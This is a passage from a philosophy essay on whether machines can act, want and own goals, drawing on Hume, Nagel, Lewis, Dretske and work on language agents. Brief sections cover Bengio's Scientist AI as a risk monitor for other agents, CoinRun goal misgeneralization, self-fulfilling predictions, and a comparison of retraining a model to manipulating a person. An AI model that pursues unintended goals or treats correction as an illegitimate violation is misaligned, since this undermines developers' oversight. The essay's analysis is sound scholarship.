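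On this evidence, Diella had the title of a minister but did not hold the office. An office-holder answers for her own actions, but the decree made Rama answer for Diella's "functioning", a word that suits equipment. Likewise, Bisha sued the people and organisations behind Diella, and investigators turned to the agency. Rama himself seems to have moved towards describing Diella as equipment. According to Zëri's *Rama* (2026), he told the United Nations General Assembly on 25 September 2026 that Albania was the first country to introduce an AI "instrument" of this kind, but one word in a speech does not establish a legal position.

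A defender of the social view can accept this verdict, because standing depends on who confers it. Timaite and Castelle quote Anicker and colleagues as saying that "not all entities can grant agency". A prime minister can call a program a minister at a press conference, but the program becomes a minister only through a legal act that officials and courts will uphold.

### Mistakes, money and offices

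The usual objection to this view is that treating something as an agent can be a mistake. Ferrario, Termine and Facchini, in *Social Misattributions in Conversations with Large Language Models*, study the risks of attributing social roles to chatbots. A lonely user might take a chatbot for a therapist and rely on a duty of care that nobody has accepted. If treating something as an agent were enough to make it one, it would be hard to see what the user got wrong.

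The reply is that money and offices also exist by recognition, and people still make mistakes about them. A twenty-euro note has its value because people accept it under rules about who may issue notes, and a forged note is still a forgery when a shopkeeper takes it. Bisha told Reuters that people in the street call her Diella and believe she is in the government. They recognise her as a minister, but they are mistaken because she was never appointed under the rules for making ministers. Similarly, a user who takes a chatbot for a therapist is mistaken about a role that has rules.

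This works less well where there are no settled rules, as with chatbots in general. Symons and Abumusab mention a user who told a therapy chatbot that she knew it wasn't real but wanted to show it her family's pictures from Disneyland. Defenders of the social view need to say whether recognition depends on her conduct, which treated the chatbot as someone to talk to, or on her belief that it wasn't real. No institution comparable to a central bank exists to decide this.

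Recognition also cannot supply every ability that goes with a role. The law can make an infant the owner of a house, but a guardian has to sell it for her. Some of what a political agent needs, such as the right to sign a contract or cast a vote in cabinet, exists because others uphold it, just as paper money can buy bread because enough people accept it. But no decree can make something understand a complaint if it lacks that ability.

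The view also cannot explain all of agency. Money depends on being accepted by people, who are not themselves money. An agent's standing likewise depends on others granting it, but they must already be able to address, trust and blame someone before they can do so. Two people might grant each other standing at the same time, as strangers do when they strike a bargain, but each still needs some ability that the other did not confer.

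## Whether anything can act without desire

When two strangers strike a bargain, each usually wants something from it, and that want can't have come from being recognised by the other. Many philosophers think every action requires such a want. Aristotle's version was that thought alone moves nothing. If this is true, a machine without wants could know a great deal about the world but could not act in it.

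### Hume's merchant

The best-known argument that nothing can act without desire comes from Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He divides reasoning into two kinds: working out relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, and learning from experience what causes what. Arithmetic alone doesn't motivate anyone to act. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to know what sum will settle his debt, and he cares about the total only because paying it will have that effect.

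Knowing what causes what does not by itself move anyone to act either. Hume points out that if we are indifferent to both a cause and its effect, learning that they are connected cannot concern us. A traveller who reads that the night train reaches Porto at six will do nothing about it unless she cares about being in Porto or about something she could do there. Hume concludes that reason only directs an impulse that comes from elsewhere.

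Hume then argues that reason can't stop someone from acting on a passion. To do that, reason would need an impulse of its own, and if it had one, it could also have started an action. What people call a struggle between reason and passion must therefore be a struggle between two passions. For Hume, a passion is unreasonable only when it comes with a false belief, such as the belief that a fruit is delicious when it isn't. Once somebody corrects the belief, the longing for the fruit stops.

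Hume concedes that beliefs can give rise to desires, as when the belief that the fruit was delicious helped to produce the longing for it. He has to say that this happens only because we already care about pleasure. His opponents deny that there must always be such a prior concern, and much of the later debate is about whether they are right.

### Two doors

Decision theory offers a simple illustration of Hume's point. It scores an act by its expected utility:

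EU(a) = Σₛ P(s|a) u(s)

Here P(s|a) is the probability of outcome s if the agent does a, and u(s), the utility of s, measures how much the agent wants s. We multiply each outcome's utility by its probability and add up the results.

Suppose a robot faces two doors. It believes there is a 0.9 chance of water behind the left door and a 0.2 chance behind the right. In the table, these beliefs stay fixed and only the utilities change.

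| u(water) | u(no water) | EU(left) | EU(right) | Better door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 9 | 2 | Left |
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 8 | Right |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | Neither |

A robot that thinks water is more likely to be behind the left door than the right will go left if it wants water and right if it wants to avoid it. If every outcome has a utility of 5, both doors have an expected utility of 5, because the probabilities for each door add up to 1. More knowledge would not break the tie, since the expected utilities would stay the same even if the robot became certain that there was water behind the left door.

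The indifferent robot might go through a door anyway, since many programs settle a tie by taking the first option on the list. But it would then take the same door wherever the water was, so its beliefs about water would not explain the movement. In *Desire as belief*, first published in 1988, Lewis (1999) writes that without desires we would never be moved more to do one thing than another, and that whatever happened would be "entirely unmotivated".

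The example of the doors shows that beliefs about what will happen cannot select an act without some ranking of outcomes, but it leaves open whether that ranking is itself a belief. The formula has separate terms for probability and utility, but an opponent of Hume can read u(s) as the agent's belief about how good s would be.

### A state that the world has to fit

*The Humean Theory of Motivation* (Smith, 1987) restates Hume's position in terms of direction of fit. Smith argues that anyone who acts for a reason has a goal, and that having a goal means being in a mental state that the world has to come to fit. Desires have this direction of fit and beliefs do not, so he concludes that a belief cannot supply the goal.

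He explains the two directions by how each state responds to contrary evidence. A belief that something is so tends to disappear when its holder perceives that it isn't, while a desire that it be so tends to survive that perception and disposes its holder to bring it about. When a traveller sees on the departure board that her flight has gone, she stops believing that it leaves at nine, but she still wants to be in Lisbon, so she walks to the ticket desk.

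Smith's account does not mention feeling, so a machine's motivational states could count as desires. But the account may be too broad. According to PhilPapers' *Desire and Motivation*, philosophers often use "desire" as a technical term for any motivational state. The danger for Smith, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, is that if anything that gets someone to act counts as a desire, it is trivially true that we have a desire whenever we act.

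The argument that machines cannot act because they have no desires assumes both that every action needs a desire and that machines have none. "Desire" has to mean the same thing in both assumptions, and it is hard to find a meaning that makes both convincing. In the broad sense of the word, it is fairly safe to say that nothing acts without a desire, but we can't assume that machines have none, because any state that steers a machine towards an outcome might be one. In the narrow sense of a felt craving, it is more plausible that machines have no desires, but less plausible that every action needs one.

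Philip Pettit replied in *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987) that Smith had neither made the central issue clear nor given arguments that would settle it for the Humean side. An opponent can grant that a desire is present whenever someone acts for a reason and still ask where the desire came from.

### Desires that follow from judgements

Immanuel Kant thought that reason could move people without any prior desire. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), he imagines a man whose prince orders him, on pain of death, to give false evidence against an honourable person. The man may not be sure that he would refuse, but he has to admit that he could, however much he loves life. Kant took this to show that recognising a duty can outweigh every inclination. He allowed that we feel respect for the moral law, but held that this feeling comes from recognising the law and does not give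 the law its authority.

A Humean will say that a man who refused to lie to save his life must have wanted to be honest more than he wanted to live. Thomas Nagel answered this kind of argument in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) by distinguishing unmotivated desires, such as hunger, which come over us, from motivated desires, which we arrive at by deliberating. Nagel agreed that anyone who acts on purpose wants to do what she does, but he thought that sometimes this is true only because a reason has moved her.

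Suppose a traveller who hates injections learns that she will need one for a trip next year. She judges that her future health is a reason to have it, and books an appointment. We can say that she wants the injection, but on Nagel's view her judgement moved her to book it, and she needn't have had the desire beforehand.

Nagel also argued that a desire and its effects are not enough to explain acting for a reason. Malicious conditioning might make a man want to put a coin in a pencil sharpener when he is thirsty. His thirst would cause the action but give him no reason for it. A man who puts the coin in a drinks machine is responding to the fact that this is a way to get a drink. Humeans can say that only the second man has the right belief about means. But a thirsty man could have that belief and still not be moved to use the machine, and most Humeans would agree that this was a failure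 of rationality.

Humeans reply to the injection case that the judgement drew on a more general desire. Sinhababu, in *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, holds that reasoning can change our desires only if its premises already include a desire. The traveller presumably wanted to stay healthy before she read about the injection. But Humeans need some evidence of this desire besides her booking the appointment, or they are assuming what they set out to prove. Their critics do not all agree with Nagel. Shaw, in *Hume's Theory of Motivation*, notes that Barry Stroud, another critic of Hume, accepts that reason alone can never produce action.

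Hume and Nagel can agree that an agent about to act is in some state that favours one outcome over another, so on either view a machine could not act for a reason while remaining indifferent to everything. They disagree about whether reasoning could produce that state from beliefs alone. If Nagel is right, a machine that began with no goals but could recognise reasons might acquire some, whereas on Hume's view it would need a goal to start with.

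### Lewis's test

Lewis discusses a hiring decision that seems to support Kant's side. A department has to choose between Neiss, your old friend, who is sensible and cooperative, and Meane, who is the opposite but slightly better at philosophy. You reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe that this would be good, all things considered. Lewis answers that some desires are warm, because we take pleasure in the prospect of fulfilling them, and others are cold, such as the desire to hire the best candidate. He says nobody ever claimed that only warm desires can move us.

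An opponent might reply that this cold desire is simply the belief that hiring Meane would be good. Lewis tested a precise version of that idea. Let A be "Meane gets the job" and let G be "it would be good if Meane got the job". Let V(A) be the strength of the agent's desire for A on a scale from 0 to 1. The desire-as-belief thesis states that for any rational agent

V(A) = P(G)

The equation has to stay true as the agent learns more, so if she learns that A is true, her desire for A must equal P(G|A), the probability of G given A. Lewis also assumed that learning A does not change how strongly she desires A, which philosophers call the Invariance assumption. Together these imply that P(G) = P(G|A). A and G must then be independent, so finding out whether Meane got the job cannot change how likely she thinks it is that it would be good.

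Suppose A and G start out independent, each with a probability of 0.5. A reliable colleague then tells the agent that at least one of them is true.

| Possibility | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A and G are both true | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Only A is true | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Only G is true | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Neither is true | 0.25 | 0 |

The news rules out the last possibility and leaves the other three equally likely. G is true in two of them, so its probability rises to 0.67. A is also true in two of the three, but G is true in only one of those two, so P(G|A) is still 0.5. A and G are no longer independent. The agent therefore can't satisfy both the thesis and Invariance if she updates her beliefs in the standard way.

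Bradley and List (2009) replied in *Desire-as-belief revisited* that the argument succeeds only where Invariance is implausible. If the agent treats facts and values as independent, and learns only facts, the thesis and Invariance can both hold. The colleague's news is different because it connects the appointment with its value. Once she thinks that what happens is evidence about what is good, learning that Meane got the job could understandably change how much she wants that outcome.

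*Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) argues more generally against the assumption. In the decision theory that Lewis used, the desirability of a proposition measures how welcome the news of its truth would be. Someone who is almost certain she will survive the day will not be excited to hear that she will. Desirability in this sense therefore changes as the agent becomes more certain, contrary to Invariance.

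The simple thesis has another problem, which the same paper illustrates with two friends, Ann and Bob, who fall overboard. We are almost certain that saving Ann would be good, and we find saving both about twice as desirable as saving her alone. If desire had to equal the probability of goodness, the probability that saving both would be good would have to be almost 2, but no probability can exceed 1.

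The thesis goes wrong here because it treats goodness as all or nothing. *Desire, belief and expectation* (Broome, 1991) proposed instead that a rational person desires something to the degree of its expected goodness, the average of how good it might be, weighted by probability. Broome thought Humeans and their opponents should both accept this, and that it was consistent with decision theory.

The proofs against the thesis assume that the proposition that A is good stays fixed while the agent learns. In *Desire Beyond Belief*, Hájek and Pettit (2004) instead allowed this proposition to change with the agent's state of mind. Lewis had already dismissed this as too easy a victory, because nothing would then make the proposition one about objective goodness. Hájek and Pettit answered that some established theories of what is good or right already make the proposition depend on the agent in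 this way.

Lewis's result therefore refutes one exact way of matching desire to belief, but it does not show that a belief about what is good can never motivate anyone. The thesis also concerns what rationality requires, so a Humean could accept that rational people desire what they believe to be good while denying that the belief motivates them.

An engineer could build a robot on Broome's principle by setting its utility for each outcome to its estimate of how good the outcome would be. These estimates would rank the two doors, which would give the robot a basis for choosing between them. But the engineer would still have to connect the ranking to the robot's wheels, because otherwise the robot could rank the left door higher and still not move.

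### Four theories of desire

Whether a language agent has desires depends on what a desire is. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2025) applies several theories of desire to language agents, and the first two verdicts in the table come from that paper. The other two are more tentative applications of theories from elsewhere in philosophy.

| Theory | To desire something is to… | Does a language agent have desires? |
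|---|---|---|
| Action | be disposed to do what would bring it about if one's beliefs were true | Yes |
| Pleasure | be disposed to enjoy its seeming to be the case | No, if it cannot be conscious |
| Reward-learning | treat it as a reward that shapes later behaviour | Perhaps in training, doubtful afterwards |
| Goodness | judge it good, or have it seem good | Only if it can represent things as good |

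Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini take their main example from an experiment by Park and colleagues (2023), who put language agents in a simulated town called Smallville. The program recorded each agent's observations as sentences in a memory file. Each day it gave the important observations to a language model, which wrote the agent's plan. One agent's initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It met every resident, invited them, asked what activities they would like, and worked their answers into its plans.

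On the action theory, this agent wanted to hold a party because it was disposed to do what would bring one about. Interpretationists, such as Davidson and Dennett, agree because little besides the party would connect all those conversations. Representational theories require an internal state that has the right content and causes the right behaviour. The sentence about the party in the agent's file seems to qualify, since it has a meaning and the program used it in planning. It differs from a sentence in a novel about what someone wants because the rest of the system acts on it.

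Some theories of desire are harder to satisfy. Psychofunctionalists define desire by the role it plays in human psychology, as science describes it, and a language agent's inner workings may be too different from ours to qualify. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that, on such a theory, language agents might not have desires.

The action theory may also count too much as desire. Warren Quinn imagined a man who is disposed to turn on any radio he sees, although he has no interest in music or news. Chris Heathwood therefore distinguishes being disposed to get something from being genuinely attracted to it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that an agent might be genuinely attracted to something when its disposition comes from reasoning towards its basic goals, rather than from habit or compulsion. The party planner would pass that test. But the man might also reason carefully about how to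 reach a radio in the next room, so Quinn could ask what makes a goal basic.

The theory may also leave some desires out. A mathematician can wish that pi were a rational number, and a completely paralysed patient can want the window open, though neither can do anything about it. Defenders can say that the patient would open the window if she could move, but it is less clear what the mathematician would do.

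The reward-learning theory defines desires by their role in learning. When someone gets what she wants, the success changes her brain and makes her more likely to do similar things again. Training changes a language model in a roughly similar way, but its weights change in response to a score, not to an outcome such as a traveller arriving in Lisbon, and they usually stay fixed while the agent is booking the trip. On this theory, then, the finished agent might not want anything. The same reasoning would have a strange result for people, since an injury that stopped someone from learning from rewards would not obviously stop her wanting lunch.

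On the goodness theory, whether a language agent has desires depends on whether it can judge one flight to be better than another, and Thomists such as Tabaczek doubt that it can. The theory also has trouble with cats, which seem to want their dinner but arguably have no idea of goodness. If cats can have desires without such an idea, a language agent that fails this test may have them too.

Robin Hill, a lecturer in computer science, rejects talk of desire in machines altogether. Writing in Communications of the ACM, Hill compares it to the idea that a printer that keeps producing blank pages is driven to use up all the paper. A neural network likewise does not want to learn what a zebra looks like, because the code only adds to or subtracts from numbers. Hill defines a volition as whatever yields a goal, and looks for a place for one in a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a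 computer. Hill considers the machine's states, its rules and the symbols on its tape, but finds that none of these explains where a goal comes from.

We should not describe the printer as wanting anything, since it does not adjust what it does in order to keep printing. Hill's search for a desire in the parts of a Turing machine is less convincing, because we would not expect to find one in a single neuron either. On the action theory, a desire belongs to how the parts work together. Hill also requires a volition to produce the goal, but we don't require this of a hungry newborn before saying that it wants food.

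### Vulcans

People who deny that machines want anything often seem to have the pleasure theory in mind, or something close to it. In *Reality+* (2022), David Chalmers describes a thought experiment that counts against this theory. He imagines a more extreme version of the Vulcans from *Star Trek*, who are known for their lack of emotion. His Vulcans are conscious, so they can see, hear and think, but they never feel pleasure, pain or any emotion. Chalmers thinks they could still have serious goals, such as advancing science or helping others.

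A Vulcan astronomer might get up at three in the morning to photograph a comet, and drive to another hill when clouds came over. She would not enjoy the photograph or be disappointed if it was blurred. We would still naturally say she wanted it, because she did all this to get it.

Hume wrote that calm desires, such as kindness to children, are "more known by their effects than by the immediate feeling". He thought that we mistake them for reason because we feel them so faintly. On his account, a desire need not involve strong feeling, though he did not say that it could involve none at all. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini add that we can conceive of an agent whose desires move it to act out of duty without any pleasure.

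The Vulcans are imaginary, so they can show that wanting and feeling are different, but not that anything actually wants without feeling. They are also conscious, so the example does not show that an unconscious machine could want something. For that, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini imagine advanced aliens visiting the Earth. We could plausibly know that the aliens had beliefs and desires while still wondering whether they were conscious. A sceptic may answer that we would be tacitly assuming that creatures who behave so much like us have experiences too.

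In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, Long, Sebo, Chalmers and colleagues (2024) also consider agency and consciousness separately, each as a possible reason why an AI system might matter morally for its own sake. On the pleasure theory, an unconscious system would have no desires, so any agency it had could not depend on them.

### Intellect without will

Some AI researchers hope to build systems that understand the world without wanting anything. In 2025 Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors proposed a design called Scientist AI, because they worried that very capable AI agents might pursue goals that endanger people. One part of the system would develop theories to explain its data. Another would use the theories to answer questions, with probabilities that reflected its uncertainty. The system would not choose actions to bring about some state of the world. Aquinas thought that every intellect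 comes with a will, so he would have had to say that the system did not really understand anything.

Bengio and his co-authors suggested using Scientist AI to check the actions of other AI agents. Suppose an agent proposes to delete some files, and Scientist AI estimates a 3% chance that this will cause serious harm. Blocking the deletion requires a separate rule, such as one that stops any action with a risk above 1%. If the limit were 5%, the agent could delete the files. The limit reflects how much risk somebody is willing to accept, and somebody also has to decide what counts as serious harm.

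A system that only answers questions could also acquire something like a goal by accident. A prediction that a bank will fail can lead customers to withdraw their money and cause the failure. If training rewarded a system whenever its predictions came true, and the system learned to favour self-fulfilling predictions, it would be choosing its outputs for their effects on the world. It would also have a motivational state by Smith's test, although nobody had asked it to do more than predict.

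*Decomposing Agency*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that agents need not be indivisible. It lists four features we generally expect agents to have, including goals and the ability to act in the world, and suggests that separate components could have important aspects of agency without being agents themselves. A country, for example, is an agent made of parts, although its most important parts are people, who are also agents.

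Language agents partly follow this pattern, since the program around the language model can store the goals, as it did in Smallville. The division is incomplete because the models themselves are inclined to carry out requests. But we can imagine a purer case, in which one component only makes plans and another only follows instructions.

Suppose a traveller asks such a planner which steps are most likely to get her to Lisbon by Friday. It returns a flight, a bus to the airport and instructions for paying. Nothing happens until she decides to book. She then writes a short script that repeats the question every few minutes, with an update on what has changed, and carries out the first step of each answer. When the flight sells out, the planner's next answer begins with a different flight, and the script books it.

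The planner is unchanged, and the script does not distinguish Lisbon from Porto. But together they keep working towards Lisbon as circumstances change, which on the action theory is enough for a desire. This leaves open whether the desire belongs to the system or only to the traveller. An engineer who inspected the planner alone would not find this desire, because it depends partly on the wording of the question and on the script's rule of doing whatever the answer recommends. If the traveller deletes the script, the planner can still work out how to reach Lisbon, but it will not book the flight.

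## Whether a goal given by others can be the machine's own

If nothing could own a goal that came from outside it, most human goals would not be people's own. Many people rely on that premise when they reason that a machine's goals are not its own because people put them there. The planner and the script kept working towards Lisbon because a traveller had asked them to, and by the same reasoning the goal was hers and not theirs.

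### The parity argument

Nobody decides to like sugar, fear heights or love their children. Natural selection favoured ancestors who had these inclinations, and parents and schools add others, such as wanting to be polite or to go to university. We still call these goals our own. The parity argument is that if an outside origin doesn't disqualify a person's goals from being their own, it can't by itself disqualify a machine's. This removes one reason for denying that machines have goals of their own, but it gives no reason to think that any machine has them.

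In *A Will Without an Owner*, an essay written with the help of the AI model Claude, Doug Smith finds a stronger version in early Buddhism. On the Buddhist view, no permanent self lies behind a person's willing. Every volition arises from earlier causes, so nobody fully authors their own goals, and it makes no sense to demand that a machine do so. The only question is whether a volition arises in the machine. Smith thinks the case for AI volition is fairly strong where willing is a matter of thought and weak where it is a matter of feeling.

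There are three good replies to the parity argument. The first is that evolution had no intentions. A liking for sugar spread because it helped our ancestors survive, whereas a company trains a model to be helpful because it wants to sell a helpful product. But parents have intentions too. A baker may bring up his daughter to take over the bakery, and she may come to want it as much as anyone wants anything.

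A designer's power to rewrite a machine's goal at will also doesn't make the goal someone else's. Suppose a surgeon could secretly remove the daughter's love of baking but never does. Her love of baking is still hers, though the surgeon's power makes it less certain that she will keep it.

The most convincing reply is that people can revise what others instilled in them. The daughter can ask whether she wants to get up at four every morning, and she can become a teacher instead. This reply concerns something she can do now, not just her history. But she has to judge the bakery by values she already has, and her upbringing gave her many of those too.

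### Brainwashed students and designed killers

Philosophers have invented many stories in which someone engineers another person's motives, mostly to test whether free will is compatible with determinism. *Manipulation and Moral Responsibility* (Cyr 2019) describes a talented student, Beth, whose professor thinks she should spend all her time studying. He orders neuroscientists to secretly brainwash her. She is surprised to find that she would rather study than go on a camping trip she had planned, but she weighs the reasons for each and stays at home.

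*Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, by De Marco and Cyr, discusses two of Alfred Mele's stories. Chuck enjoys killing people and once worked hard to rid himself of any reluctance to be cruel. Sally is one of the kindest people on Earth until a team of psychologists replaces her values with Chuck's while she sleeps. She wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour George, sees that this desire fits all her other values, and kills him. Many people hold Chuck responsible for his killings but not Sally for killing George, although the two now have similar values and can reason equally well.

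One explanation is that somebody else planned what Sally would want. But in a variant of the story, an electromagnetic storm changes a woman called Natalie in the same way. If Natalie isn't responsible either, the manipulator can't be what excuses Sally. In a separate survey, De Marco and Cyr describe such natural-force cases as the typical problem for views that focus on the manipulator. These cases are also a problem for the first reply to the parity argument, because evolution, like the storm, planned nothing. If Natalie's new goals aren't her own even though nobody planned them, the absence of a planner can't be what makes our goals our own.

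A rival explanation is that the change bypassed Sally's control over her own mind. Xiaofei Liu argues that cases like Natalie's count against this explanation, but De Marco, in *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing*, replies that they give its supporters no reason to abandon it. Mele's story of Ernie is a harder case for those supporters. A goddess called Diana creates a zygote (a fertilised egg) knowing that it will grow into a man who performs a certain act thirty years later. According to a passage quoted in *Zygote Argument Remixed*, Ernie grows up mentally healthy and exercises self-control. Diana didn't bypass his control over his mind, since he had no mind when she intervened, yet many people still think he isn't responsible for the act.

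| Case | Did someone plan the result? | Did the change replace earlier values? |
|---|---|---|
| Sally | Yes | Yes |
| Natalie | No | Yes |
| Ernie | Yes | No |
| The baker's daughter | Partly | No |
| A newly trained language model | Partly | Hardly |

A newly trained model resembles Ernie more than Sally, because it had few settled values for training to replace. If the developer later retrains it to reverse a disposition that has guided it for months, the change is more like what happened to Sally.

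Derk Pereboom uses four cases to argue that nobody is responsible in a deterministic world. In the first, neuroscientists press a button that makes Professor Plum reason selfishly, and he decides to kill White. In the second, they program him in advance. In the third, he grows up in a society that makes him selfish, and in the fourth, he becomes equally selfish through ordinary causes. Pereboom finds no relevant difference between any case and the next, so if Plum isn't responsible in the first, he isn't in the last. Michael McKenna reasons from the last case to the first. He thinks we should be undecided about whether Plum is responsible in the fourth case, and therefore about whether he is in the first. Frankfurt held that the origin of a person's motives makes no difference to how freely he acts.

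In *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, Courtenage (2023) argues that designing a machine has the same effect as covertly manipulating a person. The designers fix both what it seeks and how it chooses, so the machine can never be responsible. He exempts companies because their members have wills that the company's design doesn't control. He thinks letting a machine rewrite its own code wouldn't help, because it would judge each change by standards that came from the original design. But the baker's daughter also starts from standards she was given, so the same reasoning would cast doubt on her responsibility too.

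Courtenage allows one possible exception, which he calls weak design. If engineers told a robot only to make people happy by being happy itself, and left it to learn how, their influence might be slight enough for the robot to be responsible. He does not say how slight it must be. Gudmunsen (2025) argues more broadly in *Designing responsible agents* that designed agents can be responsible under all mainstream theories of responsibility, although some theories make them harder to design.

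These arguments are about responsibility, which requires more than having a goal. Even if Sally deserves no blame, she is the one who wants George dead, and anyone trying to protect him needs to know that. Buckareff disagrees in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, arguing that a directly manipulated agent does not exercise intentional agency at all, because the causal process runs through another agent in a deviant way. This is plausible when a scientist presses a button just before Plum starts to reason, but less so when a language agent is still acting on a disposition months after its training ended.

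### A request, a principle and a habit

Suppose a language agent is booking a trip. It looks for a flight to Lisbon because the user asked for one. It refuses to lie about the traveller's age to get a discount, because its developer wrote a principle against deception and trained the model to follow it. It also checks the price twice before paying, although nobody asked it to, because its attempts scored better in training when it did.

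The Lisbon goal is the easiest to see as borrowed. If the next user asks for Porto, the agent looks for flights to Porto, much as Taylor's payroll computer can be switched to calculating pi.

The principle against lying lasts longer than a user's request and can conflict with what the user wants, so it is not the user's goal. We can still trace it to the developer, who wrote it down. But writing a principle doesn't guarantee that the model will learn it. Training might instead teach the model a goal that nobody wrote down, such as avoiding sentences that sound like lies.

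The habit of checking prices is the hardest case for the view that a machine's purposes are always derived. A defender of that view has to say whose purpose the habit serves, and here she can point to the user, who wants a cheap flight. But a training score measures only how well an attempt did, not why. Many different dispositions could have earned the same score, so training may produce one that serves nobody's purpose.

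### The program that ran past the coin

The best-known demonstration of this used a much simpler system than a language agent. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues published experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. They trained a program by rewarding it for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they later put the coin elsewhere, the program still got past the obstacles skilfully, but it often ignored the coin and ran to the end.

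The researchers wanted the program to get the coin, and no user wanted it to run to the right. If the program's goal was to reach the right-hand end, it did not take that goal from anyone.

A sceptic can deny that the CoinRun program had a goal. *Artificial superintelligence and its limits* makes a similar objection to Max Tegmark's example of a program that controls a character in a maze, earns points by saving sheep, and learns to avoid a wolf. Tegmark says this program acquired a desire to preserve its life. The paper replies that the program learned only a sequence of moves that scored well, and would not avoid a different predator. This is a good reply if the maze never changes. But CoinRun generates new levels, in which a memorised sequence would soon send the character into an obstacle. The CoinRun program could reach the same end by many routes, which is a good sign that it had a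 goal.

The sceptic could instead call the behaviour a malfunction. Holtgrave, in *An Agent or a Tool?*, warns that a machine that doesn't do what we want isn't necessarily doing what it wants. We may not know how to use it. He imagines a painter whose robot produces unexpected pictures until she learns how to instruct it, after which she regards it as another brush. People who know the robot less well may take it for a second artist.

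Holtgrave is right that a surprising result isn't enough to show agency. But in CoinRun, the goal becomes more useful as an explanation the more we know. Someone who knew that the program headed for the right-hand end of a level could predict its behaviour in levels she had never seen, and could use it to test whether a level was passable. The program would then serve her purpose while pursuing a goal she had not given it.

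Taylor could accept all this and still say that nothing matters to the program, because a machine can pursue a goal that is no one else's without that goal mattering to it. CoinRun therefore counts against the claim that a machine's purposes always come from its makers or users, but not against the claim that an agent must care about something.

### How learning gives a state its job

Fred Dretske gave an account of how an inner state can come to steer a system's behaviour through the system's own history. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) illustrates it with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. A state of the bird's visual system correlates with the presence of red pellets. When the bird pecks at one and finds it tasty, it begins to connect that state with pecking, partly because of this correlation. On Dretske's view, the bird now believes that there are red pellets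 in front of it, and its pecking is an action because this belief governs it.

A thermostat also has a state that varies with the temperature, but an engineer connected that state to the heating. Dretske thought this difference was important because the bird's connection came from its own learning. Dennett objected that it is unclear why learning should count when evolution and design don't. Butlin admits that the learning requirement needs more defence than he gives it, but points out that dropping it would count thermostats and some plants as agents. Dretske claimed in 1993 that nothing artificial could be a product of learning, but trained neural networks make that hard to maintain.

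Butlin thinks Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, developed internal patterns that correlated with pandas, and these came to produce the label "panda" because of that correlation. But AlexNet doesn't pursue any goal, since its trainers gave it the correct answer each time and its own answer had no effect on which picture came next.

Reinforcement learning is different, because what the system does affects what it faces next. Suppose a game offers a gem worth 1 point, which ends the game, or a key worth nothing, which opens a door to a prize worth 10. In a method called Q-learning, a program keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward to expect from doing a in situation s. After each move, it corrects the estimate in the direction of this error:

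R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward it has just received, Q(s′, a′) is its estimate for the best next move, and γ discounts later rewards. Suppose γ is 0.9, every estimate starts at zero, and the program corrects each estimate by the full error. The first time it opens the door, the error is 10 + 0 − 0, so its estimate for opening the door becomes 10. The next time it takes the key, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0, so its estimate for taking the key becomes 9. The gem is worth only 1, so the program now goes for the key, although nobody rewarded it for taking the key.

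Butlin proposes that a system is an agent if it learns to produce some of its outputs because of what they lead to. It remains an agent after its training stops, because that learning still explains what it does. On this view, a second program that only learned to copy the first one's outputs would not be an agent, even if the two behaved identically. Anyone who thinks agency depends on what a system can do now will find this conclusion hard to accept.

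Butlin argued in 2022, before language agents became common, that a language model trained only to predict text is not an agent, because its predictions during training don't affect what it reads next. Training a model on whole tasks, in which each search or click changes what it sees next, seems to meet his condition.

The account is less clear about CoinRun. In training, the coin and the right-hand end were always in the same place, so the program's history does not show which of them it learned to pursue. Butlin ties a system's goals to gaining more reward, and by that standard the program failed when it ran past the coin. If we go by its behaviour in the altered levels, it succeeded at a different goal, reaching the right-hand end. This second description predicts its behaviour better, but the first fits the view that a machine's purposes are derived, because it makes the researchers'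 choice of reward the standard of success.

Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, also treats the reward function, the rule that assigns rewards, as setting a system's goals. If the rule ranks cheese above grapes, an agent that knows what its actions lead to and makes no mistakes can only choose cheese. Learning cannot reverse the ranking, since the ranking determines what counts as learning well. A higher-order reward function that chose between rankings would also have to come from somewhere. Sripada concludes that such agents cannot truly be responsible. He adds that if humans are also reinforcement learners, which he regards as an open question, then we cannot truly be responsible either.

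Sripada therefore accepts parity but draws the opposite lesson from it. His own account of human attachment, however, leaves more room for individual goals than that lesson suggests. A boy with an inborn liking for displays of athleticism and for his father's company may end up devoted to the Detroit Lions football team, which neither evolution nor a designer chose for him. CoinRun also shows that a trained system can pursue something other than what its reward function specified.

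### From chess to everything else

*Artificial superintelligence and its limits* argues that a machine with narrow desires cannot acquire broad ones by itself. The paper calls a desire productive to the extent that it can guide behaviour across many kinds of situation. A hungry rabbit that notices some salad comes to want it, and its hunger would lead it to other food elsewhere. AlphaZero, a program that plays chess far better than any human, desires only to arrange the pieces on a digital board into a winning position. If it wanted to win chess matches more generally, it might try to persuade people to play.

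The paper follows Hume in holding that a system can learn a new desire only from one it already has. AlphaZero can derive a desire to move a pawn from its desire for a winning position, but not a desire to make paper clips. A narrow system therefore stays narrow, however intelligent it becomes, unless something outside it, such as a programmer or natural selection, gives it broader desires.

Nagel would reject that starting point. It is also hard to say what makes a desire narrow. Someone who wants only to win one chess game might realise that money would buy her a coach, and so come to want money, which is useful for almost anything. A defender of the paper could reply that her original desire was productive all along, because it produced the desire for money once she had the right beliefs. But then AlphaZero may be narrow because it has no beliefs about coaches and can only move pieces,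 not because of what it wants.

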